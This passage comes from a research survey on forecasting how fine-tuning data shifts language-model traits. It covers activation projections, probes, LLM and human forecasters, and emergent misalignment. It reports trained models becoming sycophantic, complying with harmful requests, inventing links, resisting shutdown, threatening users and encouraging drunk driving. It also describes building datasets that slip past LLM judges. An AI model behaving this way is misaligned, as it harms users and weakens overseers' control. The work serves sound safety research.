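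The figure also comes from a single model and dataset. The 814 clusters include features for formatting and for an assistant-like tone, which differ between chosen and rejected responses across much of Dolci. DPO on Dolci makes the model use more bold text, tables and emojis. A few large, fairly obvious changes like these could account for much of the correlation.

A second version of the method has the harder task of identifying how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones on a particular kind of prompt. Its R² was 0.58, a correlation of about 0.76. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the drop to the many prompt groups that make up only about 0.1% of the data and may be too small to change the model noticeably. The announcement gives only the first version's higher figure, although the second version found most of the announcement's more surprising examples.

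#### Predictions confirmed on separate tests

Some predictions did hold outside Dolci's prompts. The method identified pairs in which the rejected response refuses a harmful request and the chosen response complies, often because the request is framed as a story. After DPO, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo models and Llama were all more willing to help with harmful requests on separate safety benchmarks, which is consistent with the fall in Olmo's safety-related values. However, Ai2 describes this part of the work as tracing a known regression to its source, so the prediction was not made blind.

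A better example of discovery is a group of prompts for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen responses describe the scene in detail, and the rejected ones are refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically, a behavior no one would have thought to test for. The method also found pairs that reward links to resources on sensitive topics. The trained model produced many more links, almost all to pages that don't exist.

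These examples show that the method can find real problems, but not how often its warnings are right. The method ranks about 417,000 combinations of 814 feature clusters and 512 groups of data, and Bhalla and colleagues chose some of the most striking results to report. To estimate the rate of false alarms, they would have to test a random sample of the highest-ranked predictions.

### Sycophancy about physics

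One prediction shows how a dataset's average can mislead. Goodfire expected DPO on Dolci to make models generally more sycophantic, but the average on standard sycophancy tests hardly changed. Sycophancy increased only in answers to pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics. The model answered these neutrally and factually before DPO but praised the user for asking them afterward.

Bhalla and colleagues confirmed this by writing new prompts in the style of the physics questions and having GPT-5.5 rate how much the answers praised the user. They also searched Dolci for sycophantic responses on other subjects and found few.

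An average sycophancy score for the whole dataset would almost certainly have missed the problem. If 260 out of 260,000 pairs had a score of 5 and the rest averaged 0, the mean would be 0.005. The resulting forecast of no change would be right for most questions but wrong for the physics ones. Scoring 1% of the data, which was enough to forecast Olmo's values, would include only two or three of these pairs. Averages and small samples work for traits that appear throughout a dataset, but detecting rare behaviours requires scoring every pair and looking at groups of prompts separately.

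The flat average may depend on the test. Blank and colleagues found that DPO made OLMo 3 7B much more likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure from the user. Goodfire's general benchmarks also measure other kinds of sycophancy, and the pre-DPO model already scored high on them, which left less room for an increase. A prediction of more sycophancy from this data would have been right on Blank and colleagues' test but wrong on Goodfire's benchmarks.

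Bhalla and colleagues tried to fix the physics sycophancy by changing the data or the training in several ways. The best of these reduced it on average, but not by a statistically significant amount.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

Another Goodfire study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, retrained OLMo 2 7B to check whether chosen-minus-rejected activations identify the pairs responsible for a behaviour. During DPO, the model had learned to comply with some harmful requests that it previously refused, if they came with an instruction about format. When asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, it refused every time. When the request added "no more than 50 words", it complied in 95 of 100 attempts.

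The researchers found 150 prompts that produced this pattern and averaged the difference

a(x, y₁) − a(x, y′)

over them, where y₁ is the answer from after DPO, y′ is the answer from before it, and the earlier model computes both activations. They call the resulting direction a probe. When they added it to the earlier model's activations, the model complied with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but still refused those without one. They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by the cosine between the probe and the chosen-minus-rejected difference.

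This tests only the half of the method that uses activations from before training to identify which pairs push the model along the right direction, assuming that direction is known. It is not a forecast, because the probe requires answers from a model that has already gone through DPO.

The researchers removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated DPO from the same starting point. On 120 prompts from real conversations, the rate of harmful answers was 63% lower than after training on the full dataset. When they instead kept those pairs but swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the rate fell by 78%, but the model became slightly worse at mathematics. Swapping reduces harmful answers more than removal does because it reverses each pair's effect instead of only eliminating it.

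Twenty language models wrote the responses in this dataset. Removing every pair that involved any of the four models most associated with the behaviour reduced the behaviour by 84%. A variant of the probe, which compared each pair with the 150 individual differences and kept the closest match, gave a more effective set of four models than the probe itself.

With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe did better than both a gradient-based method and an LLM judge that checked the responses for toxicity, but it did worse than both at the smallest number of removals. The probe may therefore be better at finding a large set of harmful pairs than at ranking the worst ones first. Once the probe existed, using it to rank the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the judge.

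Blank and colleagues had much less success reducing sycophancy in OLMo 3 by removing pairs according to a similar ranking. The sycophancy was spread over a large part of the data, whereas compliance with harmful requests seems to come from an identifiable set of pairs in which one response complies and the other refuses.

Even a good ranking of training pairs can't show whether training will make a behaviour more or less common. In OLMo 2's data, the highest-ranked pairs had cosines of about 0.59 with the probe, while the lowest-ranked pairs, in which the chosen response refuses, had cosines as low as −0.63. Some pairs therefore opposed compliance as strongly as others supported it, yet the model learned to comply. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes the same problem in Olmo 3, which began to validate a user's psychotic beliefs after DPO. When its training pairs were ranked, one at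 the top favoured compliance and one at the bottom favoured refusal. A ranking will have such pairs at both ends whether the behaviour increases or decreases. To predict the direction, a forecaster has to weigh all the pairs against each other, as the mean score is meant to do.

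## Comparison with language-model judges and human reviewers

A developer could skip measuring activations and ask a strong language model to read the training data and predict its effects. This doesn't require access to the weights of the model being fine-tuned, and it can warn of problems for which nobody has extracted a trait direction. Activations are therefore worth measuring only if they contain information that the language model reading the data would miss.

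Judging whether a text shows a trait is different from judging whether training on the text will cause the trait. Language models are good at the first task, at least in clear cases. Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed two people pairs of texts in which GPT-4.1-mini had scored one text below 20 for evil and the other above 70. One person agreed with the model on 28 of 30 pairs, and the other on 29. Agreement was weaker when GPT-4.1 had to tell apart four kinds of evil, such as sadism and idealism. Its average F1 score was 0.82 out of 1, where both missed cases and false alarms lower the score.

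Predicting how training on an example will change a model is harder than recognizing a trait in the example, as the insecure code and the popular chemistry answers illustrate. Yet in most comparisons with activations, the judge only has to recognize a trait. The safety classifier in the retraining experiments, for instance, estimated whether each example was unsafe and did not predict the effect of training on it.

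### Examples that pass a judge's filter

In Anthropic's retraining experiment on real conversations, a language model first removed the samples that openly showed a trait. Projection difference still picked out samples among the rest that strengthened the trait.

A judge might let through romantic roleplay and answers to underspecified questions because the individual replies can seem acceptable. An affectionate reply in a roleplay isn't insincere flattery in the usual sense, because the user asked for it, but many such replies might teach a model to say whatever pleases the user. Similarly, if a user asks for the fastest route without giving a destination and the model assumes one, the directions may be correct, but training on the example rewards guessing.

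A language model could plausibly work out both explanations if asked what training on these conversations would do. Anthropic's filter looked for samples that explicitly showed the trait, so the test doesn't establish that projections predict trait changes better than a judge would.

The test is also one-sided, because it only checked whether projection could find harmful samples that the judge had missed. Suppose 1,000 samples in a collection would strengthen sycophancy. The judge finds 700 of them, and projection finds 500, including 100 that the judge missed. The experiment could succeed because of those 100, even though the judge found more of the harmful samples overall. To compare the two methods, researchers would also have to filter by projection first and check whether a judge could find harmful samples among the rest.

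Anthropic adds that some of the examples weren't obviously problematic to human readers, but this is an informal observation, since the announcement includes no scores for human reviewers.

### Simulating training with the data's average activation

Wang and colleagues compared a different activation-based forecast with GPT-4o and a keyword search. Their method needs no trait direction. They run the n training examples through the original model and average the activations at each example's last token, separately for every layer:

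m = (1/n) Σ aᵢ

They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

h → h + αm

This method steers the model with the average of the data instead of a trait direction. Its forecast is the share of answers that show the behaviour, so it is in the same units as the result of training, unlike a projection.

The main test used data with hidden preferences. For one dataset, a model instructed to love pandas continued sequences of numbers. Other datasets came from models that favoured Ronald Reagan, the UK or New York City. Keyword searches, people and language models screened the data and removed anything that seemed related to the preference. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the remaining data and asked it for its favourite animal, leader or place. The table shows the percentage of answers that named the target.

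| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan was far too low, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. All four forecasts were rises of 7 to 13 points, while the actual changes ranged from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 89. The forecasts missed by 40.5 points on average, while predicting no change would have missed by 46. The method ranked the four changes correctly, but two of the gaps between its forecasts were only 0.2 and 0.4 points, so the order could easily have been luck.

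The New York result probably had little to do with the hidden preference, because training on ordinary data lowered the rate further, to 0.8%. The method may have detected a real difference between the two datasets while missing a much larger effect that they shared.

#### The choice of strength

The forecast depends heavily on the strength α. With the average of 32 Reagan examples, it was 18.8% at a strength of 1, 21.4% at 2 and only 3.2% at 3, where the model's text started to break down. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the forecast. Their appendix describes this as using the highest strength at which the text stays coherent, to bring out the behaviour as much as possible.

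If the highest rate becomes the forecast, the method can't predict a fall, because a strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged and the highest rate is therefore never below the current one. This would make the error on New York inevitable. Picking the highest of several noisy results would also push forecasts upward. If "best" instead meant closest to the real outcome, the result would not be a forecast, because choosing the strength would require training the model first. A fair test would choose the strength using some datasets and then apply it to others.

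Wang and colleagues also set a forecast to 0 when it differed from the current rate by less than a threshold, which varied between models and tasks. All the forecasts for ordinary data appear as 0 for this reason, so the published figures don't show how close the method came to a false alarm.

In a second test, they forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts. The rate before training was 40.75%.

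| Training data | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, safety topics | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Harmless instructions, other topics | 52.10 | 44.85 |
| Secure code | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Insecure code | 44.85 | 45.40 |

The method correctly forecast a rise for every dataset but ranked the datasets poorly, giving its highest forecasts to the two instruction datasets, which had the smallest rises. For the instruction dataset about safety topics, subtracting the average activation raised the unsafe rate to between 46% and 48%, about as much as adding it did. The forecast for that dataset is therefore weak evidence of which way the data pushes the model. For the other instruction dataset, only adding the average clearly raised the rate.

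#### Why the text-based methods scored zero

The keyword search and GPT-4o scored 0 on all the data with hidden preferences. This is weak evidence that reading the data doesn't work, because keyword searches and language models had already helped to screen it, leaving examples that such methods tend to miss.

GPT-4o also had a different task. It was told that training can pass on preferences through hidden signals, then had to rate each response for signs of pro-Reagan sentiment, including themes such as taxes and freedom. It was not asked to predict how often the trained model would name Reagan. A judge that finds no signs of pro-Reagan sentiment is in effect predicting no change, meaning the model would still name Reagan 9.4% of the time, so GPT-4o's score of 0 isn't comparable with the other forecasts.

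### Asking language models for a forecast

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues gave language models the harder task. They fine-tuned 17 models on data from their collection of 32 datasets and measured 16 failure modes, such as deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. From these results they made more than 5,000 questions, each asking for the probability that a particular dataset would meaningfully increase a particular failure in a particular model.

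Each failure was measured with 200 multiple-choice questions. In one question testing for sycophancy, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments and asks whether this is smart. Three of the answer options urge caution, and the sycophantic one praises the user's instinct. The model answers each question 20 times, and its failure rate is the share of its answers that are misaligned.

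The final test covered 426 combinations of model, dataset and failure mode, using the five most capable models and nine held-out datasets. Seventeen frontier models made forecasts from 100 training examples, a definition of the failure, sample questions and the tested model's failure rate before training. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. Models that forecast the effects of training on themselves had an AUROC of 0.448.

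A more structured reader reached 0.801. First, GPT-5 searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then uses the report to rate how coherently the data pushes a model towards each failure. Finally, a logistic regression combines four numbers: the rating for the given failure, the highest rating for any failure, how often the given failure increased in earlier training runs, and the model's own failure rate before training.

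#### Reading and base rates

Much of the structured reader's advantage over the frontier models comes from knowing how common each failure is. The table compares versions that use different information. The last column gives the AUROC computed only from comparisons between cases of the same failure.

| Information used | AUROC, all cases | AUROC within a failure |
|---|---|---|
| How often the failure increased in earlier runs | 0.713 | 0.500 |
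| The same, plus the model's failure rate before training | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| All four numbers, including the ratings of the data | 0.797 | 0.792 |

(The full version scores 0.797 here and not 0.801 because Chen and colleagues fitted it to slightly less data.)

The first version doesn't use the dataset, but it beats every frontier model. The frontier models therefore scored low partly because they lacked the base rates, and their scores don't prove that they analyze the data poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the structured reader when its prompt included the same four numbers.

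However, a base rate can't help a developer choose between datasets. It is the same for all of them, so its AUROC within a single failure is exactly 0.5. Reading the data raised this AUROC from 0.700 to 0.792, which is the best evidence in the study that a language model can forecast a dataset's effects by reading it.

Frontier models predicted trait changes more accurately when they were also given the same dataset's effects on weaker models, with AUROCs rising to between 0.72 and 0.76. A developer who can first train a small model on the data might therefore do better than one who relies on a simple prompt.

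The AUROC of 0.801 is less certain than it would be if the 426 cases were independent. They come from only 27 combinations of model and dataset, and six of the nine datasets are versions of the same collection, UltraChat. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with 200 other random splits of the data, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

#### No direct comparison with projections

Chen and colleagues did not test activation projections. They explain that methods like Wang and colleagues' need access to a model's activations, which proprietary models don't provide. But all of the five models in the final test except GPT-4.1 have public weights, so someone could compute projections for those four and compare them with the structured reader on the same cases.

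The study's closest substitute for a comparison with judges or reviewers is the model's failure rate before training, which scored only 0.410 by itself. This has no bearing on projections because the failure rate doesn't use the training data. The AUROC of 0.801 can't be compared with correlations from other studies, since they measure different things on different datasets.

A fair comparison would fit both methods to the same earlier results. The structured reader used 2,336 of them to learn how to turn its ratings into probabilities. Projections can rank datasets without earlier results, but would need similar fitting to produce probabilities. The researchers could also add the projection to the regression as a fifth number. If the forecasts improved, activations would contain information the readers missed, even if activations forecast less accurately on their own.

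Trait scores based on open-ended answers might also rank the forecasters differently, because picking a sycophantic answer from a list is not the same as being sycophantic in conversation. The outcome measure counted even very small increases as rises, and outside the harmless datasets, about 15% of the rises were smaller than one percentage point.

### Filtering with forecasts

Chen and colleagues also tested whether their forecasts help find examples to remove. They used a mixture of harmless answers, sycophantic business advice and deliberately poor coding help, known as sandbagging. A language model that judged examples one at a time found only 2% of the sandbagging. It found 9% with a more neutral prompt, and 21% when it was also given the forecasts and the reasons for them.

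The researchers then filtered 1,000 real UltraChat conversations down to 756 and compared the result with deleting 244 at random. The table shows how much training raised the rate of misaligned answers, in percentage points averaged over 15 failures.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
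| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering reduced misalignment more than random deletion did in two models, but not in GPT-4.1. In a fourth model, the data caused almost no misalignment, so filtering had little to reduce. Filtering had a larger effect when the researchers replaced a tenth of the conversations with sycophantic advice, reducing the added misalignment by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and 59% in Nemotron 3 Super.

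Filtering the data had no clear benefit in open conversation. GPT-5.5 held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1 and rated how concerning that version's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 before training, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference of 0.04 between the two trained versions is well within the margin of error, and the filtered version did no better in shorter conversations of up to 10 turns. Anthropic's retraining experiment had a clearer effect, but it used extreme samples, which is an easier test than cleaning a mostly harmless dataset.

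### Data designed to surprise its readers

Researchers have had few datasets with unexpected effects for comparing forecasters. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 such datasets. Each contains about 150 prompts and responses and makes a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, more likely to show one of eight behaviours. The behaviours include encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown and talking like someone from the nineteenth century.

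One of the datasets begins with friendly advice on using up a roast chicken, replacing cumin in taco meat and explaining addition to a child. After training on it, the model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could definitely drive home. About a third of its answers to the test questions showed at least some sign of encouraging drunk driving.

Ye and colleagues found the datasets with four search methods. In one, a language model wrote descriptions of possible datasets, and another generated examples from each. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on the examples and kept the descriptions whose data caused the behaviour without looking suspicious to three language-model judges. The first model then made small changes to these descriptions, and the cycle repeated. This search alone involved training on about 190,000 datasets.

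Three versions of GPT-5.6 read each full dataset and chose which of the eight behaviours it would cause, as a measure of how surprising the results were. All three were wrong for 20% of the datasets, and the largest version was not consistently the best. In a harder test, Claude Opus 4.8 had no list to choose from and could suggest up to four behaviours. None of its suggestions matched the actual behaviour for 19% of the datasets.

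These failure rates don't apply to ordinary data, because language models helped to reject datasets whose effects were easy to guess. Since the datasets were selected to mislead readers but not activation projections, projections might do better than readers here even if they were no better on ordinary data. Ye and colleagues did not test any activation-based forecasts.

Some of the effects are also hard for any method to predict because they aren't stable. The researchers retrained the model on 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, and only 66% produced the intended behaviour again under a strict test. Most datasets also caused other behaviours, on average four of the eighteen in that version. A forecaster could correctly predict one of these and still miss the intended behaviour.

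#### Are the effects specific to a model?

A reader could in principle forecast a dataset's effect from the text alone if the effect is the same in every model, but a model's activations should help if the effect depends on what that particular model associates with the text. Ye and colleagues trained five other models from the Qwen and Llama families on the datasets, and 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five. This suggests that many of the effects come from the data rather than from a peculiarity of one model.

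The effects that readers missed carried over from one model to another less often. Of the datasets where all three versions of GPT-5.6 identified the behaviour, 84% affected all five models, compared with 53% of those where all three missed it. Projections may therefore be most useful for the datasets that readers find hardest. But these datasets may just have weaker effects, which would be less likely to show up in every model.

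The 72% figure may be too high because the test only required each model to show the behaviour more often than it did before training. Ye and colleagues later found that ordinary training data was enough to cause such an increase for some behaviours, and their new version of the collection has a stricter rule.

### How well people forecast

Ye and colleagues also measured how well people make these forecasts. They recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, most at PhD level, and had each predict the effects of eight datasets. The participants saw ten examples from each dataset, could open the rest, and chose from the same eight behaviours. Each also received a ninth dataset whose examples openly showed one of the behaviours. The study excluded four people who failed to identify that behaviour.

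The other 21 made 168 predictions and named the intended behaviour 20.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. All of them had recognized a behaviour that was openly present in the data, which suggests that forecasting is much harder than recognition. GPT-5.6 Sol, at a very high reasoning setting, was right 57% of the time.

The study's headline figures are higher because they also count as correct any other behaviour that the dataset caused. By that standard, the researchers scored 62.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%, but guessing scored about 50%. The standard is too generous for a good comparison because training on 43 of the 64 datasets made the model resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have scored 67%, more than the researchers did. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's extra credit came from this one answer.

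People did better on the datasets where language models also did better. They scored 24 points above guessing when all three versions of GPT-5.6 had identified the behaviour, but only 5 points above when all three had missed it. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two figures, which contradicts the trend the paper describes.) People were also right more often when they felt surer, though they mostly described their answers as educated guesses.

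The gap between people and GPT-5.6 Sol is large, but the conditions weren't equal. The model read all 150 examples in every dataset, while people looked beyond the first ten in only 35% of trials and typically spent 2.6 minutes per trial. The researchers also chose the 64 datasets so that equal numbers had been misjudged by none, one, two and all three versions of GPT-5.6. This fixed the three versions' average score at 50%, regardless of their ability. The sample was probably not much easier for them than the whole collection, though, because the datasets that all three misjudged made up 25% of the sample and 20% of the collection.

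GPT-5.6 Sol did well here, while frontier models did very badly in Chen and colleagues' test, but the tasks differ. Here, the forecaster knows that the dataset causes one of eight behaviours and only has to say which. In *Alignment Forecasting*, it has to decide whether a failure will increase, and by more than harmless training would increase it, which is much closer to what a developer needs to know. People have not yet taken that test.

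Other evidence about people comes from screening, such as the annotators' checks of Wang and colleagues' data, and from anecdote, such as Anthropic's remark about the human eye. Neither shows how often people predict trait changes correctly. Researchers could compare people, language models and projections directly on Ye and colleagues' datasets, because these are public and Qwen3-1.7B is small enough that extracting trait directions for all eight behaviours would take little compute.

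## Failures across traits, models and training recipes

A projection score depends on a trait direction, the training data and the model before training. It doesn't depend on how the developer will train the model or which questions will later test it. Any of these factors can make a forecast wrong. Kowal and colleagues directly observed projections failing on flawed mathematics, but most of the other evidence comes from researchers who never projected any training data, so it gives reasons to expect failures without demonstrating them. Evidence about the training recipe is an exception, because changing only the recipe cannot change the score, so the score cannot predict any difference the recipe makes.

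### Traits without a usable direction

Zeng and colleagues sorted their 53 traits by how strongly two models showed them before steering and how much steering added. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 before steering and steering raised the score by no more than 10 points, and steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10. They called the rest intractable, either because steering hardly raised the score or because they couldn't extract a direction. Qwen3-8B had only one intractable trait, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had five in addition to evil.

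For evil, Zeng and colleagues took a direction from a variant of gpt-oss-20b that refuses less. The variant's answers averaged an evil score of 56 when it was instructed to be evil and 4 when it was instructed to be the opposite. Adding the direction to the original model raised its average score to as much as 62. The standard deviation was 44, close to the maximum possible for that average, so most answers must have been either very evil or hardly evil. When the model still refused, it had started reasoning towards a harmful answer before deciding against it. If the model kept refusing in this way after fine-tuning, a high projection could overstate how evil a reasoning model would become. Zeng and colleagues didn't use this direction to score any training data, so this failure is an inference.

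Natural traits, which made up 24 of the 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 29 in gpt-oss-20b, pose a different problem. In both models they included behaving ethically when working as an agent. A developer mostly wants to know whether training will weaken such a trait. Steering towards the trait can't show that its direction would detect a fall, because the trait has little room to rise, and the study didn't systematically steer away from it. Some directions also had unexpected effects. Adding the humour direction to gpt-oss-20b, which was already humorous, lowered its humour score by 27 points, so data that scores high on that direction might not make the model funnier.

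Traits can also interfere with each other. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at once. In 40 of 171 pairs, including evil and sycophancy, both traits were more than 20 points weaker than when steered separately. The researchers used their highest steering strength for both traits, so the traits may have weakened only because the answers became incoherent. Still, a dataset with high scores for both evil and sycophancy won't necessarily produce a model that shows both, and scoring each trait separately can't reveal this.

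### Directions that depend on the character

Researchers usually extract trait directions from a model while it plays its default assistant character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, repeats the extraction after prompting the model to play another character. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the character. When the directions differed, their steering effects and their accuracy in detecting the trait differed too. According to the paper, steering and detection may both get worse as a model moves away from its default character.

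In a more extreme case, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that steering along directions for the Big Five personality traits shifted a model's choices on a forced-choice personality test, but had no effect once the system prompt described a character. This is limited evidence against forecasting, because the description may have outweighed the steering even if the direction still measured the trait correctly.

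A forecaster should worry most about this when a dataset contains role-play, or system prompts that assign a character. But a model can also leave its default character without such a prompt. *The Assistant Axis* identifies a direction that measures how closely a model is keeping to its default assistant character, and finds that movement along it predicts when the model will slip into harmful or bizarre behaviour.

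However, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* studied Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B and reports, in both, a direction that continued to track which tasks the model preferred as different prompts and situations changed those preferences. Perhaps models represent a general property like preference in the same way across characters, but not a narrower trait like assertiveness.

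These findings concern steering and detection, so it is again an inference that forecasting would fail too. A researcher could easily test this by extracting the direction again under the characters that appear in the training data, then checking whether the ranking of datasets changes and which ranking better matches the trained models.

### Directions that steer but may rank data differently

Trait directions last surprisingly well through training, despite the dependence on character. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points during OLMo-3-7B's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The first usable directions appeared 0.22% of the way through pretraining, and they still steered the finished model after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The traits developed at different speeds, with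 evil reaching its full effect early and humour barely emerging by the end. The main findings also held in another model, Apertus-8B.

However, the earliest directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, which is an angle of roughly 73 degrees. Two directions that far apart can both steer a model and still rank datasets differently. Suppose u and v are directions of length 1, and the differences between training responses and natural responses are spread evenly over all directions. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then

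corr(u · d, v · d) = u · v = 0.3,

where d is the difference for one example. Real differences probably vary more along whatever the two directions have in common, which would raise the correlation. But a steering test that both directions pass can't tell a developer which one to use for forecasting.

The same doubt applies to different extraction prompts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried several ways of eliciting each trait. All of them produced directions that steered the model, but each emphasized a different side of the trait. A direction may also predict well for reasons unrelated to the trait it is named after. For example, a general tendency to refuse may explain many of the value forecasts for Olmo.

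A single direction may not capture misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme sports advice. They computed a direction for each kind of data by subtracting the mean activation on aligned answers from the mean on misaligned ones. The financial and sports directions had a cosine of 0.57, but this fell to 0.04 after whitening, which rescales activations so that no direction varies more than any other. The most similar pair after whitening was code and medicine, at 0.27. Code directions from separate training runs were more alike, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.

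These differences affected behaviour. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to about 10%, while removing the code direction did not reduce it. A forecaster with a single direction for evil could therefore miss data that causes misalignment in another way. Drake and Eberstadt extracted these directions from models that were already misaligned and didn't use them to score data before fine-tuning, so they haven't shown how often a forecaster would miss such data.

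### The same data in different models

The same dataset can misalign one model and leave another almost unchanged. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on the insecure code used to first demonstrate emergent misalignment. The open models ranged from 4 to 671 billion parameters, and each was trained twice with different random seeds. Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what it would do to someone who betrayed its trust, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code to separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general.

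The table shows how much worse the insecure copy scored in the five open models with a significant effect in at least one run.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

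Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs. GPT-4o also became misaligned, as in the original study. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the effect and model size was 0.67, but this depended on the few models above 200 billion parameters. The size of GPT-4o is also an outside estimate.

The count of 2 in 12 applies only to insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became significantly misaligned on the same test. That test includes questions about safety and harm, so it is closer to medicine than to code. Paulo and colleagues also found that bad advice misaligned all 11 models they tried, none larger than 14 billion parameters. The share of models that become misaligned therefore depends heavily on the dataset, but a model's susceptibility is partly consistent across datasets. In Schreiber and Goldstein's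 tests, larger models were also more affected by the medical advice, with a correlation of 0.90. For 10 of the 12 models, either both kinds of training reduced truthfulness or neither did.

These results don't prove that projections fail, because each model's score is computed from its own activations. Insecure code might have a high projection difference in DeepSeek-V3.1 and a low one in Llama-3.1-8B, in which case the score would predict the result correctly. Schreiber and Goldstein didn't measure projection differences. Comparing them across models would require a common scale, since activations are larger in some models than in others. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared steering across checkpoints, they solved a similar problem by scaling each steering vector to the average length of the activations.

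#### Represented but not expressed

A model may represent a trait without being able to express it in its output. Drake and Eberstadt found a direction in the activations of the base Qwen2.5-32B model that distinguished misaligned answers from aligned ones with an AUROC of about 0.89, but steering the model with it mainly made the text incoherent. When they added a direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining, 2.8% of the answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

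If activations can represent a trait that the model can't express, a high projection could be a false alarm. The evidence for such a gap is mixed. In a later check with adjusted steering strengths, the base model did give misaligned answers, while two instruction-tuned models resisted the same steering. Neither experiment compared training-data projections with the trained models' traits.

Model size also mattered here. After training on insecure code with the lightest version of LoRA, the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models did so at most about 2% of the time. The smallest model could still become misaligned. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers about as often as the largest model (24% and 22%).

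#### Which examples matter to which model

The individual examples that do the most damage also differ between models. Paulo and colleagues computed influence scores for the same bad advice in several models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. For car advice, the scores for most pairs of models had a Spearman correlation between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation between runs explains only part of the difference between models.

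When the researchers retrained OLMo on data filtered with another model's scores, removing the most influential examples rather than the least influential usually made less difference than it did with OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family weren't consistently better substitutes. For Qwen 2.5 7B, scores from the 14-billion-parameter version had only half the effect of its own scores.

They also tested whether features a reader can see in the advice could replace influence scores. A language model rated each example for wrongness, potential harm, user vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. The most influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were only moderate. Selecting examples by these ratings changed the retrained model's misalignment less than selecting them by influence did.

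If the worst examples differ between models, a projection, which uses the model's own activations, could capture something that a rating of the text misses. But Paulo and colleagues didn't test projections, and their influence scores partly measured how well an example teaches the narrow task. Training on only the least influential fifth of the data lowered bad advice within the original subject from about 95% to just under 80%.

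### The same data with a different training recipe

The projection difference doesn't depend on the training recipe, so it cannot predict any difference in outcome that the recipe causes. Experiments can measure how large those differences are.

For insecure code, misalignment depends heavily on the length of training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart. In DeepSeek-V3.1's first run, that copy came after 8 of 40 steps, when the model had already learned 93% of the coding task, and misalignment appeared only later. Of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, five had a copy that met this standard and had learned at least 90% of the task. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that a copy was unaffected, but misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 rose steeply after step 8.

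The researchers couldn't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they lowered its learning rate to 3% of the default. The gap between the insecure and secure models shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points, while the insecure model kept 98% of its performance on the coding task.

The results for medical advice suggest that a gentler recipe doesn't weaken every effect in proportion, so the score may not rank datasets correctly. Misalignment appeared when models had learned about 39% of the task, and no run had a safe copy that had learned 90%. Stopping early would therefore change the gap between the code and medical datasets, and could sometimes change their order.

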